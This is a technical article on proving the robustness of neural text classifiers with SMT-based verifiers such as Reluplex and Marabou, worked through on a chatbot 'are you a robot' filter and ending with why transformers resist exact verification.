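# Formal verification of robustness for neural text classifiers with SMT-based tools

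## What it means to prove that a text classifier is robust

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a small change of wording can change their output even when a human reader sees no difference in meaning. A classifier is robust on an input if harmless rewording leaves its output unchanged. Formal verification tries to prove this mathematically for every input in a defined set, whereas testing checks only a sample. Some verification tools build on SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which determine whether any values of the variables make a logical formula containing arithmetic true. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, were the first to apply a complete verifier of this type, Marabou, to natural language.

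### From a sentence to a score

Casadio and colleagues' main example is a filter for chatbots. Several proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, so its designers need a component that recognises the question. "Are you a robot?" is easy to recognise, but people also write "Am I speaking with a person?" or "I'm a man, what about you?". The R-U-A-Robot dataset holds 6,800 queries: 2,720 that call for disclosure, 3,400 that do not, and 680 ambiguous ones. Casadio and colleagues count the ambiguous queries as positive because they consider a missed question worse than a needless disclosure.

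The filter first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then gives each token a vector, mixes information between the vectors, and condenses the result into a single vector, the sentence's embedding. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), a software library for preparing verification problems, used a transformer called Sentence-BERT, whose embeddings have 384 coordinates.

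A second, much smaller network takes the embedding as input. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights and adds constants. Between layers, the network usually applies ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If "Are you a robot?" scores 2.3 for "asks about identity" and −0.7 for "asks something else", the filter treats it as a question about identity.

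The filter computes N(E(s)) for a sentence s, where E is the embedding model and N is the small network. N_c(x) is the score that N gives to class c on the vector x.

### Why tests and attacks leave the question open

A two-layer network on top of Sentence-BERT averages 93% accuracy on the R-U-A-Robot data. That accuracy is measured on a finite list of sentences, and a user may well type one that is not on it.

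Attacks search harder for errors by rewriting a sentence repeatedly until a version flips the label. One such counterexample is enough to refute robustness, but failing to find one proves little, since the search may have been poor. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports a genetic algorithm that cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack called BAE cut it to 27.6%. This was the genetic algorithm's best case, and it changed almost twice as many words as BAE, with slightly less similarity to the original text. Some of the gap may therefore come from a looser standard for which changes count as harmless. Still, anyone who had measured robustness with BAE alone would have overestimated it.

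*Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a compact language model. The filter mostly kept its high spam scores after mild word substitutions, spacing changes and the addition of a short friendly phrase. The paper concludes only that these edits did not work on this model, not that the model is broadly robust.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a language model that returns a decision with a probability instead of text. They counted only edits that preserved the correct answer, and only questions that Jev had answered correctly before the edit. Paraphrases flipped 8.0% of those decisions and synonyms 9.1%. Repeating the identical request gave a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, so random variation explains almost none of these flips. The attacker's effort again made a large difference.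 On a sample of 465 cases, a single attempt flipped 13.1% of decisions and a full search flipped 43.2%. The sample spans all the attacks in the study, including inserted arguments and commands, so 43.2% is not a rate for harmless rewording. For attacks that only edited characters, words or sentences, the single attempt worked in 0.8% of cases, and a tester who stopped there would have thought the model nearly immune. Commercial frontier models are vulnerable too. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much performance under word-level edits as open-weight models did, although paraphrases written by a language model did comparatively little damage across the models.

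### The property, and the question put to the verifier

A proof has to start by fixing the set of inputs it is about. Let S be a region, meaning a set of input vectors, usually infinite, and let c be the class that a person has assigned to it. The network N is robust on S if

for every x in S and every class j ≠ c:  N_c(x) > N_j(x)

The robot filter has two classes, so this reduces to one inequality: the "identity" score minus the other score must be above zero everywhere in S. A tie counts as a violation. So does a region where the network always gives the same wrong label, because c is the correct class, whether or not the network predicts it.

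The formula is not specific to text. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) use it in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* for networks that detect faults in satellite reaction wheels. They give each input coordinate x_i a lower limit a_i and an upper limit b_i, and require that the class of x is the target class whenever a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i for all i.

A program can't check the infinitely many vectors in S one at a time. Instead, the verifier determines whether S contains a counterexample, which is an x such that N_j(x) ≥ N_c(x) for some class j ≠ c. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the network is robust on S. If it returns "satisfiable", the network is not robust on S, and the verifier also returns a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it.

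The verifier also commonly returns "unknown" or runs out of time, and in both cases the robustness of the network on S remains open. The annual competition for these tools follows the same conventions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each specification describes a counterexample. A correct verdict earns ten points whether or not a counterexample exists, and "unknown", a timeout or a crash earns nothing. A wrong verdict loses 150 points, which suggests that the field considers a false proof much worse than no proof.

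### Three kinds of region

Everything now depends on S, and researchers on text have chosen it in quite different ways.

One option is to define the region as a set of actual sentences. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) start from a sentence of N words, w_1 to w_N, and give each word w_i a list S(w_i) of substitutes, which are its k nearest neighbours among the word vectors, up to a maximum distance. The region contains every sentence w′_1 … w′_N in which each w′_i is either the original word or an entry on its list. This set is finite, and a person can read any sentence in it and judge whether the meaning has been preserved. But a sentence of twenty words with eight substitutes for each word has 9^20 versions, about 12 billion billion, which is too many to run the classifier on. The region also covers only word-for-word substitution, so it does not include "Am I speaking with a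 person?" as a variant of "Are you a robot?"

The epsilon-cube dispenses with sentences and works on vectors. Around an embedding x̂ it takes in all vectors x that differ from x̂ by at most epsilon in every coordinate:

x̂_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x̂_i + ε  for every coordinate i

The idea comes from image recognition, where every point close to a picture is itself a picture. In text classification, however, most vectors in a cube are not the embedding of any sentence. This is one aspect of what researchers call the embedding gap, the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings they are supposed to represent. A counterexample inside a cube may therefore be a vector that no user could produce by typing.

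A semantic region is a box meant to take meaning into account. It encloses the embeddings of a sentence and several of its rewordings, running in each coordinate from the smallest value among them to the largest. Casadio and colleagues illustrate it with "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". They generate six variants through small word-level changes, such as "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?", and the seven embeddings define the box. Unlike a cube, which has the same width in all directions, the box is narrow where the embeddings are close and wide where they differ. It still contains infinitely many vectors between the seven, and the proof does not show whether those belong to sentences with the right meaning.

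A verifier represents both cubes and boxes as a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, but the limits are set in different ways.

### How much of the system the proof covers

A theorem about N covers only part of the full filter N(E(s)). Ideally, a proof would cover both parts together, from the typed characters to the scores. Casadio and colleagues explained in 2023 that they did not attempt this because the language models were too large. The base version of BERT has around 110 million trainable parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, while the strongest verifier of the time could handle networks of a few hundred thousand nodes. The team therefore kept the transformer fixed and verified only the small classifier on top. This practice continues in the 2026 competition, whose sentence-classification benchmark is a ReLU network with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

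The restriction limits what a user may conclude. Suppose a verifier proves that N assigns every vector in a box to "asks about identity". The filter will then recognise a new phrasing s if E(s) lies in that box. If the transformer maps s outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to s, even if s plainly asks about identity. Longuet and colleagues face the same limit in their satellite work, where conventional data processing comes before the networks. They verify only the networks and say that the result increases confidence in the complete algorithm, which seems the right strength of claim.

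The situation is better for classifiers that start from a fixed table of word vectors. Looking up a word involves no further network, so a bound that runs from the word vectors to the label applies to the sentences themselves. Bouri and colleagues work with classifiers of this kind, using two older and smaller architectures, LSTMs and CNNs.

### What a verifier guarantees, and how papers count it

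A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, lacks this guarantee. It samples many inputs, refines the most promising ones by optimisation, and returns "unsatisfiable" if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. The true range may be wider, so the verdict shows only that the search found no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound.

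A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the property holds. SuperSimple, from the same competition, is incomplete. After a quick search for counterexamples, it computes bounds on the scores, reports a proof if the bounds suffice, and otherwise returns "unknown". Soundness and completeness are independent, so a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Completeness also depends on the network. Marabou is complete for networks whose only non-linear function is ReLU, as Longuet and colleagues note in choosing it for their networks, which have one hidden layer of ten neurons. With other non-linear functions it can end without a verdict, and on larger networks it can run out of time.

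Most studies summarise their results as a verified rate (some papers say "verifiability"), the share of tested regions on which a verifier proves that the label is constant and correct. For regions S_1 to S_l with right classes c_1 to c_l,

verified rate = (1/l) · Σ V(N, S_i, c_i)

where V is 1 if the verifier finds a proof and 0 otherwise. The zeros lump together regions with a real counterexample, regions where the verifier returned "unknown", and timeouts. With a sound verifier the rate is thus a lower bound on the share of regions where the network is robust, and a stronger verifier can raise it without any change to the network. It also needs reading next to accuracy. A filter that labelled every input "asks about identity" would score 100% on regions drawn around positive sentences.

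### Four ways to train the classifier

The number of regions a verifier can prove robust depends heavily on how the network was trained, and most comparisons in this field are between training methods. Standard training uses only the original examples. Data augmentation adds reworded examples to the training set before training starts. At each training step, adversarial training searches a region for the input on which the network does worst, then trains on what it finds. The search can miss the true worst case, and Bouri and colleagues point out that the method gives no formal guarantee, so a verifier still has to examine the finished network. Certified training instead minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss over the region.

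## How an SMT solver decides a question about a neural network

A ReLU is in one of two modes, inactive when it outputs zero and active when it passes its input on unchanged. Fixing the mode of every ReLU would reduce the network to one linear formula, and a standard linear-programming routine could quickly find its lowest value over a box. Verification is hard because a region of embeddings usually contains inputs that put the same ReLU in different modes. Exact verifiers differ mainly in how they search through the combinations of modes.

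### From a network to a list of constraints

For the two-class robot filter, let the margin m(x) be the right class's score minus the wrong class's score. A counterexample is a vector x in the region with m(x) ≤ 0. With more classes, the solver checks whether such a vector exists for each wrong class.

The solver needs a variable for every input coordinate and two for every ReLU: b for the number that goes in and f for the number that comes out. Four groups of constraints describe a counterexample completely:

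1. The region: each input coordinate lies between its lower and its upper limit.
2. The layers: each b equals a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant.
3. The negated property: m ≤ 0.
4. The ReLUs: for each pair, either b ≤ 0 and f = 0, or b ≥ 0 and f = b.

The first three groups are linear equations and inequalities. Only the fourth makes the problem hard, because it adds one either-or choice per ReLU. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) already encoded networks this way, but avoided the choices by considering only neighbourhoods so small that no ReLU changes mode.

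A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods work. Its margin is

m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2),  with x between −1 and 1

In the form above, b₁ = x, b₂ = x − 0.2, and the negated property is 0.25 + f₁ − f₂ ≤ 0. A sketch shows that the margin is 0.25 up to x = 0, rises to 0.45 at x = 0.2, and stays there. It never reaches zero, so the network is robust on this region. Nobody can sketch a function of 384 coordinates, so a verifier has to determine robustness by calculation.

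### Reluplex: repair first, split when necessary

In a general SMT solver, one component makes the either-or choices and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. The second component usually uses the simplex method, which keeps a value for every variable such that all equations hold, though some values may lie outside their limits. At each step, it moves one of those values back within its limits and adjusts others to keep the equations true. It stops when every value is within its limits, or when no adjustment can bring some variable within its limits, which proves that no solution exists.

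A general solver can handle ReLUs by trying their modes one combination at a time, but n ReLUs have 2^n combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead extends the simplex method. Simplex allows values to be temporarily outside their limits, and Reluplex also allows a ReLU's output f to temporarily differ from ReLU(b), where b is its input. It first repairs the violated limits, then repairs the violated ReLUs by changing either b or f. If a ReLU repair pushes a value outside its limits, Reluplex repairs the limits again.

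The paper's example is a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at zero. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, and to keep the output equation true it also raises f₁, the first ReLU's output, to 0.5. This violates the first ReLU because its input, b₁, is still zero, so the algorithm raises b₁ to 0.5. Since b₁ equals x, x also becomes 0.5. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and outputs zero, so every constraint holds. The algorithm has found a solution without choosing a mode for either ReLU.

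Repairs alone do not settle the two-ReLU margin, where no counterexample exists. One possible run starts from zero, where the margin is 0.25. To reduce the margin to 0, the algorithm raises f₂ to 0.25. But b₂ is −0.2, so the algorithm raises it to 0.25 as well, which pushes x to 0.45. Then f₁ must be 0.45, which makes the margin positive again, and f₂ must rise to 0.70. That pushes x and f₁ both to 0.90, so f₂ would have to reach 1.15, above its limit of 0.8. The algorithm could keep making repairs like these forever.

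For this reason, Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits the problem in two when any pair's count reaches five. Suppose it splits on the second ReLU.

- If that ReLU is inactive, f₂ = 0, and the negated property becomes 0.25 + f₁ ≤ 0. This is impossible because f₁ cannot be negative.
- If it is active, x is at least 0.2, so the first ReLU is active as well. The margin is then 0.25 + x − (x − 0.2) = 0.45, which is not ≤ 0 either.

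Both branches fail, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the network is robust on the region. In the active branch, fixing one ReLU's mode also fixed the other's. Reluplex depends on this effect. After each change, it derives tighter limits for other variables, and whenever those limits exclude one mode of a ReLU, that ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest. When the limits contradict each other, the algorithm also traces which split caused the contradiction. If eight splits are nested and the fifth caused it, the algorithm can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once.

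"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests of the Reluplex solver on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex was compared with other solvers on eight simple questions, all of which had a solution, with a limit of four hours per question. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSAT answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast when it could avoid splitting on cases and otherwise ran out of time.

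### Bounds, binary variables, and branch and bound

Other methods use optimisation to find the lowest value the margin can take over the region, rather than searching directly for a counterexample. If a lower bound on that minimum is positive, the region is robust.

Interval arithmetic, the estimate that takes the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so b₁ lies in [−1, 1] and b₂ in [−1.2, 0.8]. After the ReLUs, f₁ lies in [0, 1] and f₂ in [0, 0.8]. The lowest margin consistent with these limits is 0.25 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.55. This negative value is not a counterexample, because it combines f₁ = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with f₂ = 0.8, which requires x = 1. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same x.

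Even when the limits don't prove the property, they show which ReLUs have a fixed mode. *SART* (2026) gives the usual three cases: if the whole input interval is positive, the output equals the input; if it is negative, the output is zero; and if it contains zero, the mode is undecided. In the example, both ReLUs would be active throughout the smaller region from 0.3 to 1, so the solver would have no modes left to search.

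For an undecided ReLU whose input lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) replaces the either-or with a variable δ that may only be 0 or 1:

f ≥ 0,  f ≥ b,  f ≤ u·δ,  f ≤ b − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force f = 0. When δ = 1, the second and fourth force f = b. The problem is now a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form that industry has spent decades building strong solvers for.

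Such solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The two upper limits on f then pull in opposite directions as δ grows, and f can be largest where they meet, at δ = (b − l)/(u − l). This gives

f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l)

Together with f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, this inequality encloses a triangle in the plane of b and f, with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, so it is the tightest convex relaxation of one ReLU by itself.

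For the second ReLU of the example, l = −1.2 and u = 0.8, so f₂ ≤ 0.4·(b₂ + 1.2), which is 0.4x + 0.4. Since f₁ is at least 0 and at least x, the margin is at least

0.25 + max(0, x) − 0.4x − 0.4

This expression is lowest at x = 0, where it equals −0.15. The estimate is much better than −0.55 but still inconclusive. At x = 0, δ is 0.5, so the second ReLU is half active in the relaxed problem and outputs 0.4, although the real one outputs zero.

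Splitting removes the error. Two ReLUs have four combinations of modes, and each combination turns the margin into a linear function on some piece of the region:

| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Values of x | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.2 | 0.25 + x | 0.25 |
| active | active | 0.2 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

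The last combination requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.2, so the verifier can discard it without computing a margin. The lowest margin over the other three is 0.25, which is the true minimum and proves robustness.

Branch and bound keeps a list of pieces of the problem, starting with the whole region, and never writes out the full table. For each piece, it computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, the piece contains no counterexample, and the algorithm prunes it. Otherwise, the algorithm tries a few concrete points in the piece. If any of them has a margin of zero or less, the search ends. If none does, the algorithm splits the piece and adds the parts to the list.

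Suppose the verifier splits the example on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0, so b₂ is at most −0.2, the second ReLU is also inactive, and the margin is 0.25. If the first ReLU is active, x lies in [0, 1] and b₂ in [−0.2, 0.8], so the second ReLU is still undecided, but its triangle is smaller, with a new upper limit of f₂ ≤ 0.8x. The margin is then at least 0.25 + x − 0.8x, which is never below 0.25. One split therefore proves the property, provided the verifier recomputes the triangle. With the old triangle, the bound for this piece would still be −0.15, and the verifier would have to split again.

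The recomputation takes time at every step, and whether it was worthwhile was still an open question in 2017. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex is a form of branch and bound. It splits on ReLU modes, and its lower bound comes from a looser relaxation that caps f at u instead of at the sloping edge of the triangle. In the example, this relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.55, no better than interval arithmetic. Planet, a rival SMT-based tool by Ruediger Ehlers, is also a form of branch and bound. It uses the triangle but builds it only once, for the whole region.

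The tools differ in how long they take on each piece. Bunel and colleagues measured about 1.5 milliseconds per piece for Planet, 0.3 seconds for Reluplex and 1.8 seconds for their own best method, which rebuilds the relaxation every time and tests possible splits before choosing one. Their method did best on the ACAS Xu questions, settling 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3% in two hours. Its careful bounds reduced the number of pieces enough to far outweigh the extra time on each. The same questions were hard for all the methods compared, especially those where the true minimum was close to zero.

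The tools have since come to share so many techniques that "SMT-based" now describes a tool's origins more than its method. For example, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report, developed from bound computation. It uses branch and bound on top of fast bounds, adds inequalities that rule out impossible solutions, and switches to a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, has the architecture of an SMT solver but also relies on relaxations to discard impossible cases.

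### Why the worst case is exponential

Even with these improvements, the problem is still NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding solutions would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Katz and colleagues prove NP-completeness with a translation from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses such as "p or q or not r" can all be true at once.

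The translation builds a network out of small parts. Let an input of 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false", so that 1 − x expresses "not x". For a clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The last layer adds up the y values of all n clauses. The sum is n only if every clause is true, so a fast way to determine whether some input gives an output of n would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

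One gap remains because an input coordinate may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add a component meant to keep each input within a small distance ε of 0 or 1, by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work, because x = 0.5 gives a sum of 0, which is allowed. The theorem still holds, and requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 instead repairs the proof, since the only solutions in [0, 1] are 0 and 1.

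The other half of the claim is that a solution is quick to check. One can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but the numbers in the counterexample might be too long to write down in reasonable time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) gives the bound on their length that this argument needs. A list of ReLU modes also serves as evidence, because once the modes are fixed only a linear program is left to solve.

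*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard even when the network has just one layer and the specification is simple. This matters for text because the classifiers being verified are usually small.

With n undecided ReLUs, there are 2^n combinations of modes. The networks in SafeNLP, the competition's sentence-classification benchmark, have 128 ReLUs, which makes about 3 × 10^38 combinations. Most of them are geometrically impossible. Each ReLU in a first layer changes mode along a flat boundary, and with a single input, n such boundaries cut the line into at most n + 1 pieces, which is why the example had three possible combinations and not four. With SafeNLP's 30 inputs, 128 boundaries can cut the space into at most about 2 × 10^29 pieces. This leaves about one in a billion of the original combinations, still far too many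 to check one by one.

A verifier can finish because a good bound rules out huge numbers of combinations at once. On one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex proved 41 networks correct and timed out on four. The whole test took about 110 hours of computing and about 1.5 million splits, whereas 300 ReLUs have about 10^90 combinations. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47, so most ReLUs never needed a split.

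The solver can prune less when the region is larger, because more ReLUs can change mode inside it and every relaxation is looser. Katz and colleagues verified cubes of different widths around the same inputs. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at epsilon = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. For text classifiers, a region has to be large enough to include real rewordings but small enough for the proof to finish.

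Proofs also tend to take longer than refutations. A counterexample is a single vector, which a lucky search can find early, but a proof has to rule out a counterexample in every branch. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) ran Marabou on 1,080 SafeNLP questions in a mode that also records its proofs. On the questions it solved, Marabou took an average of 2.9 seconds to find a counterexample and 118 seconds to complete a proof.

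### Marabou 2.0 and later versions

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. By version 2.0, its developers had replaced Reluplex as the default procedure and added most of the techniques above (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024).

Marabou first preprocesses the question. It passes bounds back and forth across all constraints until they stop improving, and any ReLU whose mode this settles becomes a linear equation. It merges variables that are equal and removes those that are constant. It also gives each ReLU an extra variable for its output minus its input, f − b, which is never negative. Setting the upper bound of this variable to zero makes the ReLU active, and setting the upper bound of f to zero makes it inactive. Each later split therefore changes only one bound, so the solver never has to add an equation during the search. By the developers' measurement, this cut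 the running time of the solver's simplex component by more than half.

Marabou next tightens the bounds on the neurons, for which it offers seven methods, from plain interval arithmetic to small mixed-integer programs. The default, known as DeepPoly or CROWN, bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons instead of by two fixed numbers, so it keeps some of the information that interval arithmetic loses when two ReLUs share an input. Each time the search reaches a new state, Marabou repeats the analysis using the limits that hold there, for the same reason that the triangle in the example had to shrink after the split.

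Within each state, Marabou now uses a procedure called DeepSoI instead of Reluplex. Reluplex repairs one violated ReLU at a time, and each repair may undo the previous one. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all ReLUs into a single cost and tries to lower it while still satisfying the relaxed linear constraints. If the cost reaches zero, the current values are a genuine counterexample. If the search stalls, Marabou splits on the ReLU that seems to have the largest effect on the cost. Users who have the optimiser Gurobi can skip this search and use Gurobi to solve the whole problem as a mixed-integer program. Wu and colleagues added this option because each approach does well on problems where the other does poorly.

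Marabou can divide a question into independent parts and solve them in parallel on several processors. It divides either the ranges of the inputs or the modes of the ReLUs. By default it divides inputs only if there are ten or fewer, which suits the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not sentence embeddings. Halving each of 30 coordinates once would give about a billion boxes. Alternatively, each processor can work on the whole question with a different random seed, and the first to finish provides the answer.

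Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 questions from earlier applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. It came second in the 2023 competition, solving 594 instances to α,β-CROWN's 721. Unlike Marabou, α,β-CROWN runs on graphics processors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two tools widens on larger networks.

Marabou's search is complete for the piecewise-linear functions it supports, which are ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, rounding and clipping. It can only approximate smooth functions. It can refine the approximation step by step for sigmoid and tanh, but not for softmax or products of two variables. A transformer's attention layers use both softmax and such products, which is one reason exact methods have been limited to the small classifier after the embedding.

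Later work has mostly added learning from failed branches, a standard technique in SMT solvers that Marabou 2.0 did not fully support. In the example, once the solver finds that ReLU 1 cannot be inactive while ReLU 2 is active, it can record the rule that ReLU 1 is active or ReLU 2 is inactive. The rule is trivial there, but in a network with 128 ReLUs, the same rule would exclude a quarter of all combinations of active and inactive states at once.

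Isac and colleagues built this into PICID, which joins Marabou to a modern solver for purely logical constraints. Whenever PICID closes a branch, it works backwards through the proof to find the choices the contradiction depends on, and records only those, so the rule is as short and general as possible. With 30 minutes for each of the 1,080 SafeNLP questions, Marabou solved 786 in its proof-recording mode, PICID solved 866, and PICID with 16 processor cores solved 895. The proof-recording mode supports only some of Marabou's features, so the ordinary version would probably solve more than 786. The best of these runs still left 185 questions unsolved, although the networks had only 128 ReLUs.

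*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method, also implemented in Marabou, for reusing such rules in later questions. This is valid when the new question is a narrower version of the old one, because a combination that is impossible in a large region is impossible in every part of it.

*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists Marabou as an entrant and SafeNLP among the competition's benchmarks. Marabou was not one of the thirteen tools that took part in 2026.

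### What a query can settle

The same method can check robustness on a cube or a box, often called local robustness, and any other property that linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs can express. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. For the robot filter, one could require the "identity" score to exceed the other by at least 1 throughout a region, which leaves a margin for small errors.

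Repeated queries also find the largest cube on which a network is robust. A proof at one epsilon also holds for every smaller one, and a counterexample also rules out robustness at every larger one, so each query can halve the range of candidates. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex found a counterexample at epsilon = 0.05 and a proof at 0.025, so the limit lies between the two, and ten more queries would narrow it down to within 0.00003. A timeout can stop the search because it doesn't show which half contains the limit. In their satellite work, Longuet and colleagues similarly used Marabou to measure how much disturbance each network tolerates before its output may change.

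Global robustness is a stronger property, which requires any two nearby inputs to get similar scores, wherever they are in the input space. The encoding contains two copies of the network, so it has twice as many ReLUs, and no small input region limits their modes. Katz and colleagues were able to verify it only for small networks.

A query cannot establish that the user has asked the right question. One of the ACAS Xu properties stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the property was wrong and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour the advice they gave before.

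The same can happen with regions of text, and the embedding gap makes it harder to notice. A verifier can prove robustness for a box whether or not the box contains a real rewording. Wu and colleagues list this gap among the obstacles to using Marabou in larger systems.

The label also comes from outside the proof. If an annotator mislabelled a sentence and the network learned the mistake, a proof will show that the network gives the wrong answer throughout the region, and the region will still count towards the verified rate. The ambiguous queries in the robot data are a milder case, because every proof about a region around one of them depends on the researchers' decision to count it as a question about identity.

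## Why exact verification breaks down on language models

Marabou and similar verifiers rely on the fact that a ReLU network reduces to linear equations and inequalities once every ReLU has a fixed mode. Transformers lack this property because they multiply values that depend on the input by each other and apply smooth nonlinear functions. They are also thousands of times larger than the classifiers that researchers have verified exactly, and approximate bounds loosen with each of their many layers. Faster computers would help with the size of these models, but much less with their nonlinear functions and depth.

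### Size

Exact verifiers already leave many queries unresolved on the SafeNLP classifiers, which have 128 ReLUs each. The number of non-linear units is a better measure of difficulty than the number of parameters, because some 23 million of BERT-base's 110 million parameters belong to its table of word vectors, which adds no difficulty to a proof that starts from the vectors. BERT-base has 12 layers, and each applies 3,072 feed-forward units, the counterpart of the ReLUs in a small classifier, at every token position. A 20-token sentence therefore involves 12 × 3,072 × 20 = 737,280 of these units, 5,760 times the number in a SafeNLP network. Even if they were all ReLUs and a small region fixed 99% of them as active or inactive, more than 7,000 would remain undecided.

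Each layer of BERT-base also has 12 attention heads, which mix information between words by multiplying numbers computed from one word by numbers computed from another. For a 20-token input, the heads perform about 7.4 million of these multiplications in total.

### Products, exponentials and divisions

An attention head computes three vectors for each word: a query q, a key k and a value v. In BERT-base each has 64 coordinates. The head then combines them in three steps:

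score_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √64

weight_ij = exp(score_ij) / (exp(score_i1) + … + exp(score_in))

output_i = weight_i1·v_1 + … + weight_in·v_n

The score is a scaled dot product. The head multiplies the query of word i and the key of word j coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and scales the sum. Softmax, the second step, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for word i is the average of all the words' values, using these weights.

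A ReLU classifier multiplies its uncertain inputs by fixed weights, but an attention head multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the sentence. If a user writes "machine" instead of "robot", the query, key and value of that word all change, and from the second layer on, so do those of every other word. The product of two uncertain numbers curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Even if a verifier fixed every ReLU in a transformer as active or inactive, millions of products and thousands of exponentials would remain, none of which a linear program can express exactly.

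The rest of the transformer causes similar problems. BERT uses GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its graph resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner, but no part of it is exactly straight. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a word's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If a verifier can only bound the standard deviation between 0.1 and 2, a coordinate that equals 1 after the subtraction could become anything from 0.5 to 10.

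A verifier can still split a problem with curved functions by dividing a variable's range into pieces. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear, but a curved function stays curved on every piece, however short, so splitting reduces the approximation error without eliminating it. The verifier could also divide the input region itself, but a word vector in BERT-base has 768 coordinates, and halving the range of each one once would give about 10^231 pieces.

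### The error in one attention score

The usual linear bound on a product shows how quickly these errors become serious. Suppose q and k are single coordinates of a query and a key, and each lies between −1 and 1. Two planes lie above the product everywhere in this square:

qk ≤ q − k + 1

qk ≤ k − q + 1

The difference between the two sides is (1 + q)(1 − k) for the upper inequality and (1 − q)(1 + k) for the lower one, and neither can be negative. The plane q − k + 1 is exact along the edges q = −1 and k = 1, but at the corner q = 1, k = −1 it equals 3, while the product is −1. The other plane is exact at that corner. At the centre of the square, both planes equal 1, but the product is 0.

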